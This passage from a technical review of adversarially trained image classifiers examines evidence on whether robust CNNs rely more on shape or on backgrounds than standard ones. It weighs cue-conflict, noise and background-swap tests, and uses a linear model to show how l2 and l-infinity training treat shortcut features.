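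The other two columns are less convincing. Shuffling hurt the more robust network badly, but it caused a drop more than half as large in the underfit network, so much of the robust network's drop may come from its being a weaker classifier. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the underfit network did about as well as the standard one on shuffled pictures, and the robust network did worse than both. On stylised pictures, the robust networks gained only three to five points over the standard network. A larger budget helped with saturation but not with stylising, which is odd if a single preference for shape explains both results.

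The results of a further experiment fit reliance on coarse structure better than reliance on outlines. When Zhang and Zhu filtered the Caltech pictures to leave only coarse changes in brightness, a robust network kept 71% of its correct labels and the standard one kept 16%. When they left only fine detail, the robust network kept 4% and the standard one 17%. They read this as more evidence for shape, because they consider textures fine detail and contours coarse. But a crisp outline is also fine detail, and a photograph reduced to fine detail looks rather like a line drawing. A network that depended on outlines should cope with such a picture, but the robust network failed almost completely.

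### Cue-conflict images

An alternative is to put shape and texture in competition. Robert Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A network that answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has followed the texture. The usual score is

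shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) applied this test to standard and robust versions of three architectures trained on ImageNet, with an ℓ2 budget of 3 for the robust versions. They also tested the networks on altered photographs, using only photographs that both versions of a network had labelled correctly before the alteration. Each cell in the table gives the standard network's result, then the robust network's.

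| Architecture | Shape bias | Shuffled | Stylised | Black and white | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26% → 65% | 35% → 17% | 6% → 9% | 20% → 35% | 8% → 9% |
| GoogLeNet | 25% → 66% | 50% → 31% | 14% → 13% | 43% → 45% | 10% → 24% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% → 70% | 58% → 34% | 11% → 16% | 17% → 54% | 4% → 22% |

In every architecture, the robust version's shape bias is higher than the standard version's by about 40 points or more. The change in performance on altered photographs varies much more between architectures. GoogLeNet's shape bias rises as much as AlexNet's, yet its robust version does slightly worse than its standard version on stylised photographs and hardly better on black-and-white ones. A high shape bias is therefore a poor predictor of how well a network performs without texture.

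The shape bias score leaves out every image on which the network gives neither the shape answer nor the texture answer. Suppose a standard network gives 200 shape answers and 600 texture answers on 1,200 images. Its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%. If a robust network gives the same 200 shape answers but only 100 texture answers, its shape bias is 200/300, or 67%, even though it is no better at recognising shapes and gives neither answer on 900 images. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, each network gave neither answer on between 323 and 531 of the 1,200 images.

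The score also doesn't measure how strongly a network relies on either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%.

Absolute figures show that the loss of texture answers only partly explains robust models' preference for shape. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) tested the published networks of Salman and colleagues, along with some transformers. The table gives the accuracy of the ResNet-50s and of people. For cue-conflict images, the correct answer is the shape.

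| Images | Standard | Robust, ℓ2 budget 3 | Robust, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | 17% | 44% | 43% | 78% |
| Silhouettes | 48% | 61% | 59% | 75% |
| Edge drawings | 24% | 26% | 26% | 87% |
| Sketches | 61% | 59% | 61% | 92% |

Robust networks give more shape answers than the standard network when shape and texture cues conflict, and the norm makes little difference. But they are hardly better at recognising edge drawings, which consist only of outlines and are the most direct test of what the maps seem to suggest. They are clearly better at recognising silhouettes, which are filled areas, and this again suggests that they rely on coarse structure.

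The evidence from transformers is also mixed. In XCiT-S12, a small transformer, adversarial training raised the share of shape answers from 26% to 47% but lowered accuracy on stylised images from 58% to 49%.

### Simpler features inside the network

Chen and colleagues also examined individual channels in their networks to find the source of the shape bias. They labelled each channel, a unit that detects one pattern across the whole picture, with the human-defined concept whose marked regions best overlapped its activity. The robust GoogLeNet had 20% fewer channels for objects and 26% fewer for object parts than the standard one, although one might expect more of both if robust networks recognised whole shapes. It also had 34% more texture channels and about twice as many colour channels. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog channels and 40 more sky channels than its standard counterpart.

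The robust models' first-layer filters, which respond directly to pixels, were also smoother. In AlexNet, they blocked most of the random noise added to pictures, while the standard network's filters let it through. Such filters should make a network less sensitive to fine speckle, which may be partly why its gradients look clean.

The robust network has more texture channels than the standard one, yet it gives more shape answers. To see how, Chen and colleagues switched off AlexNet's channels one at a time and counted how many shape and texture answers changed. In the standard network, channels labelled "texture" affected almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the robust network, they affected both about equally. A channel that detects stripes can help identify the bars of a chair as well as the coat of a zebra, so we can't tell from its label which kind of answer it supports.

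Chen and colleagues call this a bias towards simplicity, which differs from a preference for shape and better fits the failures on edge drawings and fine detail.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

More recently, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) questioned the premise that standard networks rely mainly on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, they argue that cue-conflict images bias the test against shape. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, and the transferred texture often includes colours and pieces of contour.

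Other experiments confirm that the background affects measured shape bias. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture consistently raised shape bias across 86 networks. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that the shape bias of every model it tested rose as the background texture became less prominent. Since the networks themselves did not change, the score partly reflects the design of the test images.

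Burgert and colleagues therefore weaken one cue at a time and measure what fraction of its original accuracy a network keeps. They smooth away texture with an edge-preserving filter, shuffle image patches in a 3 × 3 grid to disturb global shape, and use a 6 × 6 grid to disturb local shape as well.

| | Texture weakened | Global shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 80% | 83% | 28% |
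| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |

By this measure, the standard ResNet-50 depends far more on local shape than on texture. The modern recipe, which includes stronger data augmentation and longer training but no adversarial training, changed the result greatly. This is another reason to compare robust and standard networks whose training is otherwise the same.

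A control experiment by Burgert and colleagues changes how to interpret the earlier results, although it didn't include robust networks. Shuffling the pieces of a photograph disturbs local shape, but it also creates new edges where the pieces meet. In the control, they drew the lines of a 4 × 4 grid on pictures without moving the pieces. The standard ResNet-50 kept 81% of its accuracy, compared with 55% after real shuffling, so the lines alone caused over a third of the loss. If robust networks are more sensitive to strong edges, the lines may reduce their accuracy more, and shuffling would then exaggerate their reliance on shape. Future shuffling tests on robust networks should include this control.

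Kim and colleagues tested robust networks, including the ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues published. They made 6,000 images that each contain only a shape cue or only a texture cue. For shape, they drew an object's contours in white on black, and for texture, they rearranged patches from inside an object. They chose ten classes that people recognise by shape and ten that people recognise by texture.

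They measure sensitivity as the average of 1/r, where r is the correct label's position in the network's ranking of all its labels. If the correct label comes first, second and tenth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.53. Unlike the shape bias, sensitivity can change for one cue without changing for the other.

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias, cue-conflict | Sensitivity to shape | Sensitivity to texture |
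|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Robust, ℓ2 budget 0.05 | 27% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Robust, ℓ2 budget 1 | 53% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Robust, ℓ2 budget 5 | 74% | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Robust, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 64% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Robust, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 74% | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The shape bias more than triples, but sensitivity to shape doesn't rise with the budget, and at the largest ℓ2 budget it is well below the standard network's. Across 12 robust networks, preference shifted significantly towards shape on cue-conflict images (p = 0.00005) but didn't change significantly on single-cue images (p = 0.489).

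Kim and colleagues found no change in preference for shape or texture after adversarial training. This is a serious problem for the claim that robust models recognise objects by shape, but doesn't refute it. They had expected this result and counted it as a sign that their benchmark worked, although someone who expected a shift could count it against the benchmark. They did find a significant difference (p = 0.006) on classes with less distinctive shapes and textures, which they consider unreliable for this purpose. They also ran two other recent tests on the same networks and found a significant difference with only one.

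Sensitivity to shape is 0.67 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, drops to 0.51 at 0.1 and rises to 0.57 at 0.25. Each budget has only one network, so some of this variation may be due to the random seed.

Single-cue images test whether a network can use shape when no other cue is available, while cue-conflict images test which cue it follows when shape and texture conflict. Robust networks may fail to pick up the texture added to a cue-conflict image, and so follow its shape more often without being any better at recognising shapes. That would reconcile most of these results, but it is a weaker claim than the one the maps suggest.

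### What the maps added

The maps suggested the hypothesis but provided little of the evidence for it, because the accuracies above don't depend on them. The tests that most directly checked what the maps appear to show used edge drawings and white contours, and their results supported it least.

Zhang and Zhu's maps added information about location, which accuracy can't provide. On stylised pictures, the robust network's gradient still followed the original object rather than the painted strokes around it. But the network correctly labelled only about a fifth of the Caltech pictures it had got right before they were stylised, so its gradient can evidently follow an object's outline even when the network doesn't recognise the object.

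They also trained networks against an adversary that warps the picture slightly instead of changing its pixel values. These networks resisted PGD attacks about as poorly as standard ones, and their maps did not resemble those of PGD-trained networks. Testing the warp-trained networks on stylised and single-cue images would help separate the two effects. If they used shape more than a standard network does, that would show that a network can rely on shape without having a clean, outlined map.

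Attribution maps would be more useful if they predicted which pictures a change of shape would affect. To test this on a single robust network, a researcher could sort pictures by the share of the gradient that lies on the object's outline, then blur the outline in each picture and, as a control, blur an equal area elsewhere. If the network loses more confidence on pictures with a high share, but only when the outline is blurred, then the outlines in its maps at least partly reflect its use of shape.

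## Testing whether robust models rely more on backgrounds

When researchers added noise to objects and backgrounds separately and counted how many images the models still labeled correctly, robust ResNets were more sensitive to backgrounds, relative to objects, than standard ones. By contrast, measurements of where attribution falls seem to support the idea that robust models ignore backgrounds. For example, a robust model's attribution map may trace a dog and leave the lawn dark.

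### Attribution inside and outside the object

Santos and colleagues measured attribution on STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 photographs in ten classes such as ships, birds and horses. From each class, they took 40 pictures that were classified with low confidence (below 0.5), 40 with intermediate confidence and 40 with high confidence (0.9 or more). They drew a mask by hand around the object in each of these 1,200 pictures. For each picture, network and attribution method, they divided the mean attribution inside the mask by the mean attribution outside it.

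For every method except guided backpropagation, five of the six, this ratio was higher for networks trained with PGD than for standard networks trained with Adam. Santos and colleagues also plotted the full distribution of integrated gradients for four example pictures. The largest difference was that the PGD network gave background pixels less attribution. Santos and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks learn to locate the object, and speculate that these networks do this by detecting where the texture changes.

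For the PGD networks, the ratio also rose with confidence when the maps came from input gradients, input × gradient or integrated gradients. Santos and colleagues suggest that these three methods can identify models that are right for the right reasons. But a clear object on a plain background could produce both high confidence and a high ratio, whatever the network relies on in harder pictures.

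The ratio compares average attribution per pixel, so a high value doesn't mean that most of the attribution is on the object. If an object covers 20% of an image and its pixels have three times the average attribution of background pixels, the background still has 57% of the total.

### Noise on the object and on the background

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) measured changes in accuracy instead. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, with an outline of every object. They froze each pretrained network and trained a new linear head on its features for the ten classes. On unaltered photographs, a standard ResNet-50 reached 99.1% accuracy and a robust one with an ℓ2 budget of 3 reached 93.8%.

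They then added Gaussian noise to either the object or the background at seven strengths, with standard deviations from 30 to 210 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. They repeated this ten times per picture at each strength, for about 350,000 trials per network. If a network relies on a region, noise there should lower its accuracy.

Some networks withstand noise better than others wherever it falls, so a simple difference between the two accuracies would be misleading. Moayeri and colleagues therefore defined relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) as

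RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

where a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the mean of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that mean. For example, two accuracies that average 0.70 can be at most 0.60 apart, at 1.00 and 0.40.

Suppose a network's accuracy is 0.80 with noise on the background and 0.60 with noise on the object. Its RFS is 0.20/0.60, or 0.33. A network with accuracies of 0.55 and 0.50 has an RFS of 0.05/0.95, or 0.05, so noise on the background lowers its accuracy almost as much as noise on the object. A negative RFS would mean that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object.

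Robust ResNets had the lowest average RFS of all the groups tested, far below standard ResNets. The result was nearly the same when Moayeri and colleagues fixed the total ℓ2 length of the noise, so that a large background didn't receive more noise than a small object. Replacing the background with plain grey also lowered accuracy most for robust ResNets and SimCLR, a network trained without labels.

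They also made Grad-CAM maps for the same networks and pictures, and measured how much the area with values of at least half the maximum overlapped with the object. The average overlap was similar across models whose RFS differed widely. The maps for robust ResNets aligned closely with the object, even though these models had the lowest RFS. Maps and noise tests therefore give conflicting results even within a single study, so differences between datasets can't be the only explanation.

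### Twenty robust models

The RIVAL10 experiments included only four robust networks, all trained with ℓ2 attacks. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) extended the comparison to 20 of the networks that Salman and colleagues published. These were one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

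The researchers first used two test sets that are harder than ImageNet for different reasons. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with noise, blur and other corruptions, which affect objects and backgrounds alike. ObjectNet contains new photographs of household objects in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Because robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary pictures, the researchers divided each network's accuracy on the harder set by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was about the same for standard and robust networks on ImageNet-C, but lower for robust networks on ObjectNet.

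The ObjectNet result is consistent with robust models relying more on backgrounds, but a model that used only the object could also misclassify a chair lying on its side. The other four tests separate the background from the object more directly.

One test uses Salient ImageNet, which Singla and Feizi (2021) created to locate core and spurious features in ImageNet pictures. They took the neurons in the second-to-last layer of a robust ResNet-50 that contributed most to each class. Crowd workers looked at the pictures and regions that activated each neuron most, and judged whether the neuron responded to the object or to something else. Singla and Feizi then used each neuron's activation map to mark its feature in more pictures.

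A standard ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.4% of the pictures in the class "drake", a male duck. Adding noise to any one spurious feature, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any one core feature, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the dataset from 232 classes to all 1,000, as Salient ImageNet-1M. It also defined relative core sensitivity (RCS), which uses the same formula as RFS but adds noise inside or outside the core regions instead of the whole object. RCS tests the original 1,000-class classifier, so it doesn't require a new head.

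ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds use cut-out objects pasted onto new backgrounds. ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes, and its test compares accuracy with backgrounds from the same class to accuracy with random ones. The difference is called the background gap. Because both versions involve pasting, the gap mostly reflects the loss of a helpful background. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training pictures show landbirds on land or waterbirds on water. The test trains a new linear head on a network's frozen features, then measures how much less accurate the network is when bird and background don't match.

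| Test | ℓ2 networks | ℓ∞ networks |
|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10 | RFS falls as the budget rises | RFS also falls |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | RCS falls as the budget rises | RCS doesn't fall |
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 have a larger background gap than the standard network | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 have a larger gap than the standard network | 6 of 10 |

On ImageNet-9, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for the robust ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5. These are relative losses, which matters because the robust network starts with lower accuracy.

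All these tests provide evidence that ℓ2 training increases reliance on backgrounds. The evidence for ℓ∞ training is weak, since five or six networks out of ten is about what chance would produce. In a wider ResNet-50, some ℓ∞ networks even had smaller gaps than the standard one. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found in synthetic data that ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on a shortcut if its correlation with the label is moderate or the core feature is easy to learn. There may therefore be no single answer for all robust models.

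### How certain the difference is

Santos and colleagues question the RIVAL10 result because the study gave no uncertainty estimates and appears to have tested few settings for robust ResNets. Without uncertainty estimates, a difference between two groups of networks could reflect which networks happened to be in each group.

The study of twenty models largely addresses the complaint about settings, because it covers two norms with five budgets each and includes tests that don't involve noise. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi also repeated their experiments on 21 other networks and got broadly similar results. These networks included ten robust versions of the wider ResNet-50 and robust versions of five other architectures.

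These results do not fully answer the complaint about uncertainty, because the published collection has only one seed for each setting. If each ℓ2 network had an independent 50% chance of a larger Waterbirds gap than its standard counterpart, the chance of all ten having one would be 1 in 1,024. But the comparisons aren't independent, because each standard network is the baseline for five of them. One standard network with an unusually small gap could therefore affect five results at once.

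Singla and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how much RCS varies between training runs. They trained four standard ResNet-50s and report an RCS of 0.624 ± 0.035. If 0.035 is a standard deviation, the difference between two independently trained networks would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. The published ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 3 has an RCS 0.155 below the standard network's, or about three of these standard deviations. The one with a budget of 1 has an RCS 0.015 above the standard network's, which is well within the variation. The estimate is rough because the four runs used different training settings and robust networks may vary more or less than standard ones.

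Robust networks might also have larger background gaps because they are less accurate. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) notes that the study that introduced ImageNet-9 found less reliance on backgrounds in more accurate models. The Waterbirds results suggest that lower accuracy is not the whole explanation. Even the ℓ2 networks with a small budget of 0.25 had larger gaps, though their ImageNet accuracy was only 1.7 points lower for the ResNet-50 and 2.4 points for the ResNet-18.

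Another check is to compare the standard ResNet-18 with the robust ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1, which requires no new ImageNet training. Their ImageNet accuracies are almost the same, at 69.8% and 70.4%, so if the robust model has the larger gap, lost accuracy is a less likely cause. However, the architectures differ, and a standard ResNet-50 stopped early in training would be a better control.

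### How both results could be right

Attribution and noise tests measure different quantities, so they can rank two models differently even when both measurements are correct. For example, two linear classifiers might each score a picture with four object pixels and four background pixels. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel in one region changes a classifier's score by a random amount whose standard deviation is σ · √(Σwᵢ²), where the sum covers the weights in that region.

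| Object weights | Background weights | Attribution ratio, object to background | Effect of object noise | Effect of background noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 4σ | 2σ |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 2.67 | 4σ | 3σ |

The classifier with the sparser background weights has a higher attribution ratio, yet background noise affects it more. Its background attribution is lower on average but concentrated in one pixel, and squaring the weights makes that pixel count for more. So the lower average background attribution that Santos and colleagues saw in their examples doesn't guarantee less sensitivity to background noise.

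Sparsity can also raise the ratio without changing which pixels rank highest. Suppose the object's pixels have attributions of 4 and 2, and the background's have 2 and 1. The ratio is 2. Squaring all four values makes the map sparser and raises the ratio to 4, but the order of the pixels stays the same. Counting how many of the top 10% of pixels lie on the object would avoid this problem, because squaring can't change that count.

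This explanation fits ℓ∞ training better than ℓ2 training, because Lunk and colleagues found that only ℓ∞ training made gradients sparser. Santos and colleagues probably used ℓ∞ training, because their FGSM and PGD networks share a budget of 0.13, and FGSM changes each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, as an ℓ∞ attack does. Sparsity could therefore have raised their networks' ratios. It is less likely to explain the low RFS of the RIVAL10 networks, which had ℓ2 training.

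It also doesn't easily explain their Grad-CAM result. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, but on STL-10 they also had a higher ratio for PGD networks. Nourelahi and colleagues used Grad-CAM on ImageNet networks and found no significant difference in localisation between standard and robust ones, so the STL-10 result may depend on the training data.

### Leakage, data and norms

Feature leakage could make the attribution ratio higher for robust models than for standard ones even if both rely on the same features. If standard networks trained on STL-10 show feature leakage, as those trained on BlockMNIST do, their attribution maps mark background areas where objects appear in other images. Adversarial training would then lower background attribution by removing these false marks.

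Researchers could test for leakage by checking where in the background the attribution falls. Fatima and colleagues found that objects in ImageNet are mostly near the centre of the image and rarely in the corners. If leakage explains the extra background attribution in standard ImageNet networks, that attribution should be strongest in background areas near the centre and weak in the corners. If the networks instead respond to water or grass, it should appear wherever the water or grass is.

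The training data also differed. Santos and colleagues trained on only 5,000 STL-10 pictures, whereas the networks in the RIVAL10 study learned their features from ImageNet. A background that helps to identify one of 1,000 classes may be of little use when there are only ten, and the reverse can also be true. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi suggest the number of classes as a reason for the difference between RFS and RCS in ℓ∞ networks. With 1,000 classes, a smaller change may be enough to make a background resemble another class's, so the background would be less useful to a robust model.

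Measured reliance on backgrounds also depends on the size of the objects. Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled the holes, and pasted the objects at several sizes onto either the original background or one chosen at random. For a standard ResNet-50 and a centred object 112 pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture, the random background lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 46.6%, a relative loss of 29%. For an object 56 pixels wide, it lowered accuracy from 38.6% to 8.7%, a relative loss of 77%. Two studies of the same networks could therefore measure different amounts of reliance because the objects in their pictures had different sizes.

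Differences in norm could also explain why some of the results disagree. If Santos and colleagues used ℓ∞ training, their finding doesn't conflict with the larger background gaps of ℓ2 networks on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds. But the norm can't explain all the results, because RFS on RIVAL10 fell with ℓ∞ training too.

### What noise does to a robust model

Noise may remove more of the information in a region for some models than for others, which would bias comparisons based on noise tests. Gaussian noise hides fine detail but leaves coarse structure visible. Chen and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of a robust AlexNet blocked most random noise, and other experiments suggest that robust models rely on coarse structure. Noise on an object may therefore harm a robust model less and give it a low RFS, even if the model uses only the object.

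Singla and colleagues' accuracy measurements on Salient ImageNet-1M show how much this could matter. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy each network lost to noise. The last column is the difference between the two losses divided by their sum.

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Lost, noise outside the core | Lost, noise on the core | RCS | Difference / sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
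| ResNet-18, standard | 85.4% | 6.7 | 37.2 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 budget 1 | 86.4% | 11.1 | 47.4 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 budget 3 | 80.8% | 8.0 | 32.8 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 92.2% | 7.8 | 34.6 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 budget 1 | 91.7% | 7.1 | 35.5 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 budget 3 | 82.0% | 5.1 | 25.7 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 has a much lower RCS than the standard one, but it loses less accuracy to noise outside the core. Its RCS is low partly because it also loses less accuracy to noise on the core. Among the ResNet-18s, the robust networks lose more accuracy than the standard one to noise outside the core.

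Part of the fall in RCS comes from its denominator, which allows for accuracy under noise of up to 100%. A network that labels only 82% of unaltered pictures correctly is unlikely to come close to that. The last column instead uses each network's accuracy on unaltered pictures as the limit. This turns the fall for the ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 into a slight rise, from 0.63 to 0.67, but the fall for the ResNet-18s remains. The choice of limit therefore clearly affects the conclusion, though the new limit isn't strict, since noise outside the core slightly raised the accuracy of a few other networks.

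This problem is smaller on RIVAL10, where robust and standard networks have more similar accuracy on unaltered images. RFS also stayed fairly constant for ResNets as the noise grew stronger, and the upper limit hardly affects the formula when accuracy is low. The denominator therefore probably doesn't explain the low RFS of robust ResNets, but the coarse structure that survives the noise still could.

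Salient ImageNet may also be biased because its regions come from the neurons of a robust ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The marked core may leave out parts of an object that only standard networks use. Noise on those parts would count as background noise, which would lower standard networks' RCS and make them look more dependent on backgrounds. This bias is therefore unlikely to explain why robust networks have lower RCS. RIVAL10 avoids the problem because people drew its outlines.

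ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds are better evidence than any of the noise tests because they replace one real background with another. On both, nearly all the ℓ2 networks depended more on backgrounds than the standard networks did. ℓ2 training therefore probably increases reliance on backgrounds, despite the cleaner maps. Waterbirds is slightly less direct evidence because its new heads may weight the features differently than the original classifiers did.

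### An experiment that would decide

No study in this dispute has used the same matched models and pictures to measure both attribution ratios and the effect of replacing backgrounds. RIVAL10 suits such a study because its object outlines allow both measurements. Santos and colleagues also trained networks on RIVAL10, but measured attribution inside and outside objects only on STL-10.

For a first version, the researchers could use the published ResNets and train only new heads. A conclusive version needs at least five seeds for each kind of training: standard, ℓ2, ℓ∞, standard training stopped early to match the robust networks' accuracy, and training on random noise. The RIVAL10 test set includes pictures from ImageNet's training set, so the researchers should exclude them when training the networks.

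For each test picture, they would paste the object onto a background from its own class and onto one from another class. They would then take these measurements from every network:

1. The attribution ratio on both versions, using input gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, along with the share of the top 10% of pixels that lie on the object.
2. The change in the logit difference between the object's class and the other background's class when the background changes, and the change in accuracy.
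3. The effect of noise on the object and on the background, from very weak to strong, on the same logit difference.

The attribution maps should also be computed for the logit difference, so that the maps and the interventions concern the same decision. Dividing each change in the logit difference by its spread over unaltered pictures would make the changes comparable between networks with different confidence.

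The very weak noise tests whether the gradient maps accurately predict the effect of small changes. For noise with standard deviation σ in a region, the predicted effect is σ · √(Σgᵢ²), where gᵢ is the gradient at each pixel there. If this prediction holds for weak noise but not for a change of background, the map is accurate for tiny changes but uninformative about realistic ones.

| Attribution ratio in robust networks | Effect of changing the background on robust networks | Most likely explanation |
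|---|---|---|
| Higher | Smaller | Robust networks rely less on backgrounds, and the noise tests were misleading |
| Higher | About the same | The maps differ because of sparsity or leakage |
| Higher | Larger | The maps point in the wrong direction |
| About the same | Larger | The maps miss a real difference |

The answer may well differ between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks, so the analysis should treat them separately. It should also test whether maps are useful for individual pictures. The researchers could rank each network's pictures by the share of attribution on the background and check whether changing the background affects the top-ranked pictures more. If it does for robust networks but not for standard ones, researchers can use a robust network's map to identify the pictures in which it relies on the background, even if comparing average ratios can't show which kind of network relies on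 backgrounds more.

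## When adversarial training favours a shortcut

Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty robust networks and found that those trained against ℓ2 attacks relied more on backgrounds than standard networks did in nearly every test, while ℓ∞ training had mixed effects. They also derived a similar pattern from a linear model. An ℓ2 adversary has one perturbation budget for all the features together, so a predictor that spreads its reliance over more features, shortcuts included, forces the adversary to spread that budget too. An ℓ∞ adversary can change every feature as much as it could change one alone, so adding a shortcut gives no protection unless the shortcut is too large for the budget to disturb much.

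### A linear model with a shortcut

The model predicts a number Y instead of a class:

Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W

X is the list of feature values, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. θ* holds the true weights, ⟨X, θ*⟩ is the sum of each feature times its weight, and W is normal noise with variance σ_w². The true weight of every shortcut is zero. A shortcut still predicts Y because it is correlated with the core features, but it adds no information about Y beyond what they provide.

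Take a linear predictor with weights θ. On unaltered data its error is normally distributed with mean zero and variance

σθ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*) + σ_w²

which is also its standard loss, the average squared error. An adversary with budget ε under the ℓp norm can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where ℓq is the dual norm, and will always move it in the direction that makes the error larger. The average squared error under attack is then

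c₂·σθ² + (c₁·σθ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Here c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. At ε = 0 the loss is σθ², and the best weights are θ*, which ignore the shortcut. When ε is positive, reducing ‖θ‖_q can lower the loss even if it increases the ordinary error.

The worked example has one core feature and one shortcut, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The true weights are (1, 0), the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and ε = 0.5. The table compares a predictor that uses only the core feature with one that uses both equally. In the last row, the shortcut's values are three times as large, and its weight is a third as large to compensate.

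| Weights (core, shortcut) | Standard loss | Largest shift, ℓ2 attack | ℓ2 loss | Largest shift, ℓ∞ attack | ℓ∞ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.340 | 0.50 | 0.340 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.323 | 0.50 | 0.505 |
| (0.5, 0.167), shortcut tripled | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.232 | 0.33 | 0.301 |

In the first two rows, only the ℓ2 loss is lower for the shared weights. The ℓ2 adversary can move the core feature by 0.5 if it leaves the shortcut unchanged, but only by 0.35 if it moves both equally. The ℓ∞ adversary can move both by 0.5, so the shared weights are just as exposed to it, and their ordinary error is larger.

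Neither pair of weights is optimal, but the conclusion also holds at the optimum, where the weights are about (0.69, 0.25) for the ℓ2 loss and (0.93, 0) for the ℓ∞ loss. A similar contrast exists between ridge regression, which tends to share weight among correlated features, and the lasso, which tends to keep one and drop the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues show that adversarial training in linear regression can be equivalent to either method.

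Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights for five features, two of them core. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the shortcuts' share of the squared weights rose with the attack budget. They explain this as the equilibrium of a game between the predictor and the adversary. If the predictor used only core features, the adversary would attack only those, making the shortcuts relatively more reliable. The reverse would happen if it used only shortcuts, so the predictor ends up using both.

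If the two correlated features in the example become independent at test time, the standard loss of the shared weights rises from 0.06 to 0.51, while the loss of the core-only weights stays at 0.01.

### Scale lets the shortcut in and hides it

Tripling the shortcut's scale reverses the ℓ∞ result. The loss for shared weights falls to 0.301, below the 0.340 for the core-only weights, because a change of 0.5 is now small compared with the shortcut's variation. With a correlation of 0.9, the best ℓ∞ weights include the shortcut whenever its scale is more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times that of the core feature.

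The same change of scale makes the shortcut harder to see in a gradient map. Suppose the core feature has the value 1, the tripled shortcut has the value 3, and each contributes 0.5 to the prediction. The gradient is then (0.5, 0.167), which is three times as large for the core feature as for the shortcut. Input × gradient gives (0.5, 0.5), which matches their equal contributions.

Setting the features to zero one at a time also gives 0.5 for each. Both maps are correct, as in the investment example of Ancona and colleagues, but someone who looked only at the gradient would conclude that the predictor mostly uses the core feature.

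In this model, ℓ∞ training favours shortcuts with large values and small gradients. A dark background in a robust network's gradient map could therefore mean either that the network ignores the background or that it responds only to large changes there. Noise tests can mislead in the same way, because adding equally strong noise to each feature disturbs the prediction three times as much through the core feature as through the shortcut. Replacing a feature's value with another realistic one would show that the model relies on both equally.

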